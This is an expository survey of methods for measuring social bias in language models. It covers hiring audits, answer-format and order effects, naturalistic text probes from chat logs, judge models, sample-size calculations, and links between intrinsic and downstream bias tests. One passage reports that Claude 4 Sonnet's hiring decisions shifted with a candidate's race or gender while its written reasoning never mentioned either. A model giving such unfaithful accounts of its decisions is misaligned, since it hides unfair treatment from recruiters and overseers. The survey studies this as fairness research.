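Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of female surgeons and 90 percent of male ones, a gap of −10 points. If 20 of every 100 surgeons are women, the model finds 16 women and 72 men. Women then make up 18 percent of the surgeons it finds, compared with 20 percent of the profession. A recruiting tool that searched for surgeons this way would slightly worsen the existing imbalance.

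Unlike the two versions of a résumé in an audit, these biographies describe different people. Female and male surgeons may write about different specialties or achievements, so the gap can reflect the content of the biographies as well as the model's treatment of gender. Swapping the names and pronouns within each biography would separate these two causes. The TPR also does not count people whom the model wrongly labels as surgeons, and those errors could matter as much to a recruiter as the surgeons it misses.

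### Hiring audits

Hiring audits are closer to a use that regulators care about. In the rating experiment from *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong and colleagues used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and two anonymous versions. GPT-3.5 scored the résumés on overall rating, willingness to interview and suitability for hiring. Gender changed the interview score by only a fraction of a point.

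Their other experiment gave GPT-3.5 a name and had it write the résumé. The model listed less experience for women and gave candidates with Asian and Hispanic names signs of immigration, such as non-native English and education outside the United States. The experiments plausibly differ because a complete résumé contains almost everything the model needs to give a score, so the name adds little. When the name is the only information, the model has to invent the rest, and stereotypes can influence the result more.

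A 2023 audit by Veldanda and colleagues also found no detectable race or gender bias, but later papers disagree about how informative it was. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* objects that the audit used real résumés that differed in education, experience and skills, which could hide the effect of a name. But Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, say the audit created contrasting versions of the résumés by changing the names. If each résumé appeared under names from every group, differences in quality would affect all groups equally, and the objection would be much weaker.

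*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is a much larger audit. It matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job postings and tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model had to decide whether to invite the candidate to a phone screening. The candidates came in pairs, with profiles that were identical except for the name. The model saw one profile at a time and could answer only yes or no.

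Most pairs in such a design are uninformative, because the model gives both candidates the same answer. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, in which one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, favored the White candidate in 953 pairs and the Black candidate in 443, out of 24,024:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The corresponding gap in a field experiment with 108 large American employers was 1.6 points. To test whether an imbalance could be due to chance, the audit uses McNemar's test, where b and c are the two counts of discordant pairs:

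χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5, the test statistic is about 186, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. But the size of the gap matters more in practice, because with 24,024 pairs even a small imbalance can be highly significant. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 94 percent of pairs.

On gender, GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested significantly favored women, by 0.18 points to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and the other two showed no gap. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either race or gender. The audit suggests that changes in alignment training explain the reversal. This is plausible, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, so we can't tell from the data whether the reversal reflects a general trend or something peculiar to GPT-3.5.

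Another large audit found bias in the opposite direction. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job postings and asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview. Most models favored men, especially for better-paid jobs, and women's callback rates were lower in male-dominated occupations. Release dates alone therefore do not predict the direction of bias. The two audits used different models and postings, but the difference in what they asked the models could matter just as much.

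### Scores, yes-or-no answers and forced choices

The same slight preference can look negligible or overwhelming depending on the answer format. Suppose a model rates every man 80.1 out of 100 and an otherwise identical woman 80.0, a gap of a tenth of a point. If it has to choose between the two and always picks the higher-rated candidate, it chooses the man every time. If it has to answer yes or no for each candidate, the preference changes the answer only when the threshold for yes falls between the two ratings.

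This may be why paired comparisons showed more bias than single judgments in the study by Bai and colleagues and in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*. Another possible explanation is that a model may have learned to compensate for gender when it is more noticeable, as it is when a man and a woman are placed side by side. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by having the model rate each candidate separately and then choose between them. If the choices follow the small differences in ratings, the comparison has probably amplified an existing preference, but if they contradict the ratings, the comparison itself has changed the model's behavior.

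A forced choice between equally qualified candidates can show how a model breaks ties. It exaggerates the consequences for a typical vacancy, where candidates differ in qualifications and a preference worth a tenth of a point would seldom change who is chosen. The result also depends on the order in which the candidates appear. Suppose a model chooses the woman 75 percent of the time when she is listed first and 35 percent when she is listed second. A study that always listed her first would report 75 percent, but the average over both orders is 55 percent, a slight preference for women.

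Researchers should therefore present every pair in both orders and report the order effect along with the gender gap. In this example the model chooses the first candidate 70 percent of the time, so position matters more than gender, and an applicant might lose the job because of where the software listed her. Researchers should also vary the position of the "unknown" option in multiple-choice tests such as BBQ.

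Numerical answers can reveal differences that a yes or no would hide. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked a model for dollar figures for people with different names. In one hiring scenario with little context, the average was $105,779 for men's names and $102,826 for women's, about 3 percent less, while the averages for Black and White names were almost the same. For a security guard, the averages for men and women were nearly equal, but the average for White names was about 2 percent higher than for Black names. Whether the model appears to underpay women therefore depends on which job the researcher chooses.

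### Refusals and one-sided answers

Refusals are harder to score in hiring audits than in BBQ, because the audits have no answer option that represents them. Suppose a model is given 100 résumés under women's names and answers yes to 60, no to 20 and refuses the other 20. Given the same number under men's names, it answers yes to 60 and no to 40. The acceptance rates are 75 percent for women and 60 percent for men if the researcher drops the refusals, but 60 percent for both if refusals count as rejections.

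A study can count a refusal as a rejection or exclude it, but neither treatment is always right. An applicant whose résumé produces a refusal may go to a human reviewer at one company and be dropped from the list at another. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* excludes any response that contains neither a yes nor a no, which is reasonable when such responses are rare and equally common in all groups. A study should report the refusal rate for each group so that readers can check whether these conditions hold.

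Gaps between groups can also vanish when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer. When Karvonen and Marks instructed models to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost every résumé, so they used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that condition. Researchers can avoid this with a pilot test to find a threshold at which the model accepts a moderate share of candidates.

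### Realistic details in a hiring prompt

Most audits give the model a résumé and a short instruction, whereas a company's prompt would probably also describe the company and what it is looking for. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such details change the result. They took 111 of the information technology résumés from the audit by Veldanda and colleagues, varied the names, and told each model not to discriminate, averaging the results over four wordings of this instruction.

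With simple prompts, four open models showed gaps of about 2 percentage points or less between Black and White candidates. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from a public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps favored women and were generally smaller.

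Meta's description contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favor underrepresented groups. Karvonen and Marks removed these phrases and found gaps of similar size, so the phrases do not explain the result. Every condition also included an instruction against discrimination, which might have caused the gaps, so the experiments don't show what the company details would do without it. The wording of the instruction also mattered, and the gap reached 15 points in some combinations of model, context and wording. An audit that uses a single prompt may therefore measure the effect of wording that another employer would write differently.

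The answer format also affected the result here. The racial gap in the Meta condition disappeared when the three commercial models had to write brief reasoning before deciding, but it returned when the prompt also demanded candidates in the top 10 percent. Someone who tested only one of these conditions could have reported that reasoning removes the bias or that it does not, depending on which one they tested.

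These results describe models from 2024 and 2025. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* included newer models and found smaller gaps, mostly in the same direction. Its prompts contained real company names, job titles and locations but no descriptions of company culture, so the smaller gaps may be due to the prompts rather than progress in the models.

Removing names from résumés does not necessarily remove bias. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous résumés that mentioned membership in a college's alumni network. Open models favored candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, so this comparison alone does not establish that the models were responding to race.

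An experiment on the models' hidden states supports the interpretation that the models used the college as a clue to race. Karvonen and Marks found directions associated with race and gender using a separate set of invented scenarios. They then shifted each hidden state to the midpoint between the groups along those directions, which considerably reduced the gap between the colleges.

Reading a model's explanations would not have revealed this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter who reviews one application at a time would see a plausible justification for each decision, and would find the difference only by submitting the same résumé under another name.

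Even these prompts leave out much of real recruitment. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they typically lacked a detailed job description, and no audit described here follows a candidate through interviews to an offer. A gap in callbacks is direct evidence about a screening tool that uses a similar prompt and answer format. A researcher studying a tool that ranks a whole pool of applicants, or summarizes them for a recruiter, would need to test that task.

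## Measuring bias in realistic generated text

Naturalistic output probes look for bias in the longer text that people ask chatbots to write, such as a summary of a job applicant's career for a recruiter. Summaries of men's and women's careers could differ in the achievements they mention, their warmth or their length. These probes take more work than decision probes because the request has to resemble one that people really send, and letters and stories have no correct answer to score them against.

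In a typical study, the researcher finds requests that people make, writes versions that differ only in a name or other group cue, has the model answer each version many times, scores the answers, and estimates how much of any difference could be due to chance.

### Finding requests in conversation logs

Two large public collections show what people ask chatbots. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the conversations. They gathered about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. They classified a sample of 1,000 opening requests, of which 61.9 percent asked for creative writing or other assistance, 13.6 percent for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and 6.7 percent for computer code.

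The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), holds a million conversations with 25 models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions in which users probe and compare models. A common request there may therefore be a test from someone who had no use for the answer. The messages average about 70 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 296 in WildChat.

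WildChat has biases. Zhao and colleagues think that most of its users are connected with the technology industry, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under an account. The collection is also aging. A larger version runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations before September 2024, because later traffic has huge spikes that do not look like ordinary conversation.

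Researchers usually clean the logs before sampling from them. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, removed immediate refusals and adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable requests, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. A bias study may do better to keep some requests that the original model refused, since a newer model might refuse them for one group only. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) merged overlapping topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and dropped several that did not suit its purpose, including sentences about job roles. Researchers studying gender and occupation would want to examine those sentences before discarding them.

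Rarer requests sometimes have more at stake than common ones. A letter of recommendation, for example, usually matters more to someone's career than a story does. Researchers studying serious harm may therefore be justified in choosing a rarer task, but to support a claim about typical use, they need to sample requests in proportion to their frequency.

### Writing matched prompts

The group cue can describe the person the text is about, such as the subject of a reference letter, or the user who makes the request. Tests using these two kinds of cue measure different constructs. A model might write equally good letters about women and men and still give simpler explanations to users who are women.

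Names are the usual cue, but they differ in more than gender or race. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) cites evidence that a name's frequency and its number of tokens can each affect a model's response. A comparison between a common White name and a rare Black one may therefore partly measure the model's familiarity with the names. Matching the names on both properties reduces this problem.

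Adding a cue can also make a realistic request unrealistic. In an example from *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025), a user named Abigail says she is applying to be a police officer and asks the model to "describe their qualifications and likely success in the role." The wording switches from "I" to "their", and few applicants would ask a chatbot to invent their qualifications. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) stays closer to real use. It adds the user's name and role to questions modeled on actual exchanges with librarians, such as how a university's sports teams got their name.

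As with BOLD, free-form text alone doesn't make a probe naturalistic. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) asked models for essays on questions such as why women are better leaders than men. Users probably seldom ask models to compare groups so openly.

The model then has to answer each version repeatedly, because its replies to the same prompt vary. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a request for five "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. How often it chose each meaning depended on which of two names the user had, but the difference disappeared when the team changed "5" to "some". A study therefore needs several wordings as well as repeated answers.

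### Scoring long text

**Word counts.** The simplest score is a count, such as how many stories have a male lead. Anyone can check it by hand, although the researcher needs a rule for leads whose gender is unstated. Lists of words for qualities such as leadership or warmth involve more judgment. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) uses nine lists to study reference letters. "Lead" is on both the leadership list and the masculine list, so each use raises both scores. "Most" counts as high praise, even in "most people".

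A trained classifier can recognize a style without relying on fixed words, but two classifiers for the same quality may disagree. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors on WildChat. One flagged 8.12 percent of user messages and the other 6.05 percent, but only 3.73 percent were flagged by both. Manual checks showed that most messages flagged by just one detector were toxic, so each detector had missed many toxic messages. Classifier errors distort a bias score when they affect some groups more than others, as when classifiers overflag African-American English.

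A language model can act as a judge, reading whole replies and comparing them at low cost. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* notes that such judgments can be sensitive to order, length and style. Eloundou and colleagues found a more basic problem. When they told the judge which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the labels. They solved this by hiding the labels. They then asked the judge which reply would be the stereotypical one for each group, and showed it every pair in both orders.

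**Human raters.** People are the natural standard for how a text comes across, but they are expensive. Eloundou and colleagues collected 13,000 judgments from 454 people. These covered only about 300 pairs of replies and would have cost around $10,000 at the published rates. Most large studies therefore use people to check a model judge. Jeung and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 93.3 percent of their human labels, slightly more than the 91.7 percent agreement between people. This is possible because two annotators settled the final labels through discussion, and the judge can be closer to their consensus than they first were to each other.

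A judge that works for one kind of bias may fail for another. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human rating in the study by Eloundou and colleagues.

| What the judge rated | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Harmful gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Asian and White names | 0.75 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Black and White names | 0.67 |
| Harmful stereotypes, Hispanic and White names | 0.34 |
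| Use of technical terms | 0.67 |
| Use of simpler language | 0.48 |

Both GPT-4o and the human raters saw a stereotype when a joke for Kimberly mentioned a designer handbag and the same joke for Robert mentioned a sports car. They disagreed about a pair in which Lisa's reply was modest and Andrew's was boastful. GPT-4o rated it 0.96 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average human rating was 0.07. Even the correlation for gender may overstate agreement, because the team chose pairs to cover the whole range of ratings, and extreme cases are easier to agree on than ordinary ones. The team concluded that judges from other companies were not substantially better than GPT-4o. This is true for gender, but the largest Llama model's correlation on the Hispanic and White comparison was 0.69, twice GPT-4o's.

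### How many outputs a study needs

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) measures bias by the gender ratio of characters in stories about occupations. Suppose a model writes 30 stories about a surgeon, and 21 have a male lead and 9 a female one. The male share p is 0.7, and the male-minus-female difference is

d = (21 − 9) / 30 = 0.4

Its standard error, which measures how much d would typically vary between samples of this size, is

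SE = 2 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.17

The 95 percent interval is 0.4 ± 1.96 × SE, or about 0.07 to 0.73, which corresponds to male leads in 54 to 86 percent of stories. The sample is good evidence of a lean toward male leads but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

Halving the error takes four times as many stories, as the table shows for the same 70 percent share.

| Stories | Standard error | 95% interval for d |
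|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| 120 | 0.08 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| 480 | 0.04 | 0.32 to 0.48 |

Comparing occupations requires even more data. If 70 percent of lead characters are male in stories about one occupation and 60 percent in stories about another, a researcher needs roughly 350 stories about each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A count of zero in a small sample also leaves the true rate uncertain. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had models write profiles of invented people, usually 50 per group. When none of the 50 had a given trait, such as conservative politics, the confidence interval for the true rate extended to about 7 percent. When none of 500 had it, the interval extended to 0.76 percent.

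These calculations treat the stories as independent, which is reasonable only for a claim about one particular prompt. Suppose the 30 stories came from three wordings, ten from each, and stories from the same wording had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would then be 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 30 stories would give about as much information as 11 independent ones. The interval would widen to between −0.15 and 0.95, which includes zero. Adding more wordings would narrow the interval more than adding stories from the same three.

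Pairing replies by prompt removes some of the noise. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave two models the same 30 career-advice prompts for each group, so that an unusually gloomy question affected every group alike. The models granted access equally across groups, but the tone of their advice differed. The paper highlights the largest gaps, which would need confirmation on new prompts because the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* accounts for chance by comparing two replies to the same group as well as replies to different groups. If replies to two women differ as much as replies to a woman and a man, the second difference is not evidence of bias.

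### Reference letters

In an early study of a realistic writing task, Wan and colleagues first had ChatGPT write letters from a bare description, such as a 20-year-old student named Kelly or Joseph. Two names, five ages and twelve occupations gave 120 letters, one for each combination. The odds of a word from the masculine list were 1.25 times as high in Joseph's letters as in Kelly's, and the odds of a word from the feminine list were 0.85 times as high. These figures are only suggestive, because they are based on one name per gender and come without a margin of error.

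The main experiment gave the models more information. Wan and colleagues took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the names and pronouns so that each biography appeared once as a man's and once as a woman's. They used these to generate 6,028 letters with ChatGPT and 4,228 usable ones with Alpaca, an open model. Classifiers then labeled each sentence as formal or informal, positive or negative, and agentic or communal. Agentic language presents a person as a leader or achiever, and communal language presents a person as warm and helpful.

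For each gap, the table gives the t statistic, which is the difference in scores between men's and women's letters divided by its standard error. Positive values mean higher scores for men.

| Share of sentences that are | ChatGPT | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.48 (p = 0.07) | 3.04 (p = 0.001) |
| Positive | 5.93 (p < 0.001) | 1.47 (p = 0.07) |
| Agentic | 10.47 (p < 0.001) | 8.42 (p < 0.001) |

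Wan and colleagues call all six gaps significant, but they use a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Only four are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The agency result is the strongest, but with 3,014 letters per gender, ChatGPT's t of 10.47 corresponds to a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations, which is small by convention.

The agency classifier adds uncertainty. Wan and colleagues trained it on about 600 biographies that ChatGPT had rewritten in an agentic or communal style. It was right about 90 percent of the time on a test set of around 60, with a margin of error of about 8 points. ChatGPT rewrote each biography both ways, which should have kept the classifier from treating "she" as a sign of communal language. Swapping the pronouns in finished letters and scoring them again would test this directly.

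The paper also concludes that the models amplify bias in the sentences they invent without support from the biography, but its tests do not establish this. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than the women's letters as a whole. For men, the paper tested only whether invented sentences were more agentic, and the p-value of 1.00 means they were clearly less so. Invented sentences may therefore be less agentic for everyone. To show amplification, a study would have to compare the gender gap in the invented sentences with the gap in the rest of the letter.

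The letters are realistic in form, but their subjects are less so. Comedian was the most common occupation in the dataset, and the model was prompted to write as a "prestigious" member of the subject's profession. Someone studying university admissions would need biographies of students.

### First-person fairness

Eloundou and colleagues studied bias toward the user rather than toward the person a text describes, and they call its absence first-person fairness. They used real messages from paying ChatGPT subscribers. A model sorted 11.4 million of these messages into 66 common tasks in nine domains, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. The tasks covered 30 percent of the messages. The team kept 1.1 million prompts and generated new replies to them, varying the user's name.

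For gender, the team chose the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in American birth records since 1960. ChatGPT received the name through either Memory, which stores facts from earlier chats, or Custom Instructions, a profile that the user writes. The judge then compared the replies for a female name with those for a male name.

Some replies will match a stereotype by accident. Suppose ChatGPT answers the "ECE" request with education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, and in another quarter it will be the other way round. The team therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

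net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it)

In this example the net rate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, as it should be.

Across random chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 percent for all six models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent when users asked for a story. The other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Measuring rates this low requires very large samples, since a rate of one in a thousand produces only about ten cases in 10,000 pairs. The team found no significant differences in the quality of replies. In four models, rates before the final stage of training were roughly 3 to 12 times as high, which suggests this stage reduces the bias.

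Net rates were about twice as high when the model learned the name through Memory rather than Custom Instructions, although the tasks ranked almost identically under both methods. The message that accompanies Custom Instructions says the profile is irrelevant to 99 percent of requests. The low rates therefore apply to ChatGPT with that message in place, and another company's product could behave differently with the same model.

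The team also had the judge list any consistent differences in style. Replies to women's names were simpler in 52.1 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Because the judge's ratings of simplicity agreed poorly with people's, Eloundou and colleagues present these findings as a proof of concept.

Changing the name leaves out other ways users differ. Women and men may write differently or ask about different things, and a model might respond to that even if it ignores names. The study also used only the first message of each chat, because a different reply would have led the user to write something else. About 41 percent of WildChat conversations continue beyond one exchange. OpenAI tested its own products with its own judge on private data, so outsiders can repeat the method on public prompts but can't check the original figures.

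### Models that remember the user

Since then, researchers have tested models that know more about the user than a name. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) gave 15 models stored user profiles and tested their understanding of emotional situations. The profiles significantly changed the performance of 11 models. The accuracy of several strong models differed between wealthy, well-connected users and users facing economic or social barriers. Because the correct answers did not depend on the user, lower accuracy for one group means worse service, so a gap in accuracy is easier to interpret than a difference in tone. The test is more artificial than a real chat, but group differences also appeared when the models gave emotional advice.

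*MemBubble* (2026) uses a more realistic design. It builds 1,000 test cases from real conversations, runs them through actual memory systems and samples many replies to each request to measure whether memory narrows the range of answers. It doesn't compare social groups, but a bias study could use the same design to test whether memory narrows career suggestions more for women than for men.

The evidence is mixed on whether users want such differences, which developers might defend as personalization. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters preferred replies that used memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and replies without it in 41.9 percent. When the prompt encouraged heavier use of memory, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent.

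### Judging realism and harm

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*, Malaviya (2025) calls a test ecologically valid if its results generalize to real-world contexts. Researchers often decide for themselves whether a prompt meets this standard. Wan and colleagues justified their choice of task by citing press reports and online discussions of people using ChatGPT to write letters. This evidence supports the task but not the exact wording of the prompts.

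Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 prompts from a published set of decision scenarios, such as loan approvals, with the same number of random chats, and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters by content. The clusters separated the two sources with 99.7 percent accuracy. A researcher could run the same check on new test prompts by mixing them with logged requests for the same task and seeing whether an algorithm, or a person, can pick out the artificial ones. Comparing within a task matters because a rare but genuine request would also stand out from ordinary chats. People who do the work can also judge things that the logs don't show, such as whether a teacher would send a request for a letter and use the result.

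Even a perfectly realistic probe measures only text. A difference in the wording of a reference letter harms an applicant only if the user leaves the wording in, a reader responds to it, and that response affects a decision. Wan and colleagues cite research in which readers see applicants described in agentic language as more hirable. But *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) notes that earlier work on gendered language in letters is largely descriptive or correlational, so it can't establish how much a few communal sentences hurt an applicant's chances. An experiment could show each member of an admissions staff one of two versions of a letter and compare the ratings.

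Some differences are harmless or even welcome. Eloundou and colleagues found that stories for users with women's names had slightly more female main characters, which many users might like. A model can also be biased without treating groups differently. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of how gender bias passes from a model into students' writing, a neutrally prompted model wrote career essays with much the same masculine default for women and men. A probe that only compares the two groups would score those essays as nearly unbiased.

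## Whether results at one level predict results at another

A simple test of bias, such as a word-pairing exercise or a set of multiple-choice questions, might predict the results of a realistic one in several senses. A company choosing a model needs to know whether the model that shows the least bias on the simple test also shows the least on the realistic one. A researcher studying a single model may ask whether the stereotypes it follows most closely in word pairings are also the strongest in the letters it writes. A developer wants to know whether a change that lowers the bias score on the simple test will also make the model's ordinary output fairer. Two tests can agree in one of these senses but not the others, and published studies differ in which one they checked.

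### Word vectors and fine-tuned models

In 2020, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues deliberately made static word embeddings more or less biased and measured whether bias in applications built on them changed in the same direction. One method removed a small share of the training sentences, either those that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or those that contradict it. The other adjusted the vectors after training, moving "she" and "housekeeper" apart to reduce bias or closer together to increase it. After each change, they recalculated the WEAT score and retrained the application.

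One application identified whom a pronoun refers to in English sentences, and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The study measured an application's bias as the gap between groups in either precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds). It combined these tasks and gaps with two types of embedding, word2vec and fastText, and several WEAT word lists, for a total of 32 comparisons.

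The relationship was clearest in the pronoun task with word2vec, where WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps. WEAT and the pronoun task were well matched because both rely on words for careers. FastText, which builds a word's vector partly from letter sequences it shares with other words, showed no significant correlation. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was positive when the team had adjusted finished vectors but negative when it had changed the training text. The Spanish results showed no positive relationship for gender and only an isolated one for migrants, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think is probably noise. A developer who lowered a WEAT score therefore could not assume that the application had become fairer.

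Cao and colleagues compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For each test, they calculated a score for every group, such as each race, and used the variance of those scores as the measure of the model's bias. They correlated the variances from intrinsic tests with those from tasks, such as detecting toxic comments and continuing BOLD's sentence openings. The comparisons with BOLD included only 12 models because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text.

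Most of the correlations were weak, and their signs varied. StereoSet's correlation with stereotypes in the generated text was −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion, none of them significant. Cao and colleagues suspected that some pairs of tests measured different things. The embedding test CEAT, for example, used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the tasks measured toxicity. They replaced CEAT's words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones, and its correlation with toxicity in the generated text changed as follows.

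| Groups compared | Pleasant and unpleasant words | Toxic and non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Religion | 0.19 | 0.56 |

The correlations with the two toxicity-detection tasks also rose for all three kinds of group, though none exceeded 0.49. This is reasonable evidence that a mismatch can hide a relationship. The correlation of 0.91 is less reliable than it looks, because it is the largest of many and comes from only 12 models.

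Correcting other mismatches had less effect and left the correlation between StereoSet and BOLD close to zero. The two cover different racial groups, and limiting both to the same four raised the correlation from −0.18 to 0.08 (p = 0.80). Using StereoSet's own sentences as openings for the generated text raised it from −0.18 to 0.02 (p = 0.98).

Cao and colleagues also found that some of BOLD's openings about religion contained toxic or stereotyped text, which could make a continuation more toxic regardless of the model's own tendencies. After they filtered these out, the correlation between CEAT and the sentiment of the generated text rose from −0.42 to 0.11. They report a similar rise to 0.10 for StereoSet, but the correlation in their main results was already 0.10.

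The scores also depended on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are when it generates text. In a small test with five prompts, raising GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of negative sentences from 4.6 to 15.6 percent. Tests on embeddings don't use temperature, so the choice of temperature can weaken the correlation between their results and those of tests on generated text.

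Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five BERT-type models on BiasInBios and compared the resulting gender gaps with several intrinsic scores. They conclude that current intrinsic measures do not correlate with unfair allocation in tasks, but also recommend a variant of WEAT because it seems to correlate well with some forms of task bias. Five models are too few to resolve this, since a correlation across five models has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

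The 2023 study by Ladhak and colleagues, described earlier, tested the link between people's names and their nationalities both before and after fine-tuning, so it avoided one problem that Cao and colleagues identified. Lum and colleagues list it among six studies that, in their view, largely found upstream measures to be of little use for judging downstream bias. But Cao and colleagues cite one of the six, from 2021, as evidence that bias in the upstream model significantly affects fairness in the downstream task.

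Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned for a task, whereas people usually adapt current models by writing a prompt. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports that, in contrast to the earlier findings, gender bias in pre-trained models such as Mistral and Falcon does carry over when they are prompted to do a task. This is plausible because prompting, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change a model's weights. The older findings may therefore underestimate how much bias carries over in chatbots.

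### Next-word probabilities and realistic writing

Lum and colleagues made the closest comparison between an abstract test and realistic writing. Their abstract test was the next-word test described earlier, with openings such as "accountant is". They wrote three realistic tasks about the same 40 occupations, half with a male majority and half with a female one:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation
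- a profile of an imagined user in that occupation, of the kind that product designers write
- a short paragraph about someone in the occupation, for people learning English

Nine models wrote 30 or 64 texts for each task and occupation. The researchers counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and as female otherwise. They used three formulas to score both the next-word test and the written texts. For each occupation, pₘ is the male share and p_f the female share, while pₛ is the share that matches the occupation's majority gender and pₐ the share that doesn't:

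neutrality = mean of |pₘ − p_f|

skew = mean of (pₘ − p_f)

stereotype = mean of (pₛ − pₐ)

A higher neutrality score means that a model is further from an even split, despite the score's name. The next table applies the formulas to three invented models and two occupations.

| Model | Male share, surgeon | Male share, nurse | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
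| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

All three models are equally far from an even split. Model A follows the stereotypes, B makes nearly everyone male, and C reverses the stereotypes. A report that gave only the neutrality score would treat them as the same.

Lum and colleagues could run the next-word test on only seven of the models (three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM). They ranked these models by each score and correlated the rankings.

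| Next-word test compared with | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Paragraphs for learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12, and none of the nine correlations is significant. With seven models, the estimates are also very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the highest correlation, 0.57, runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, a range that includes both a weak negative relationship and a very strong positive one.

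Lum and colleagues also tested whether the next-word test could be used to choose a model. For each formula, they checked whether the least biased model on the next-word test was also the least biased on each of the three realistic tasks. It was not in any of the nine comparisons. A random choice would be right about one time in seven, so if the comparisons were independent, it would be wrong in all nine about a quarter of the time. Among the three Llama models alone, the least biased model on the next-word test was also the least biased on the realistic task in three of nine comparisons, the rate expected by chance.

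Results on the realistic tasks did not predict each other either. Across all nine models, the correlation averaged over the three formulas was 0.04 between stories and user profiles, 0.06 between stories and learners' paragraphs, and 0.18 between profiles and paragraphs. A company that chose the least biased model for bedtime stories would therefore have little reason to expect it to be the least biased for teaching materials.

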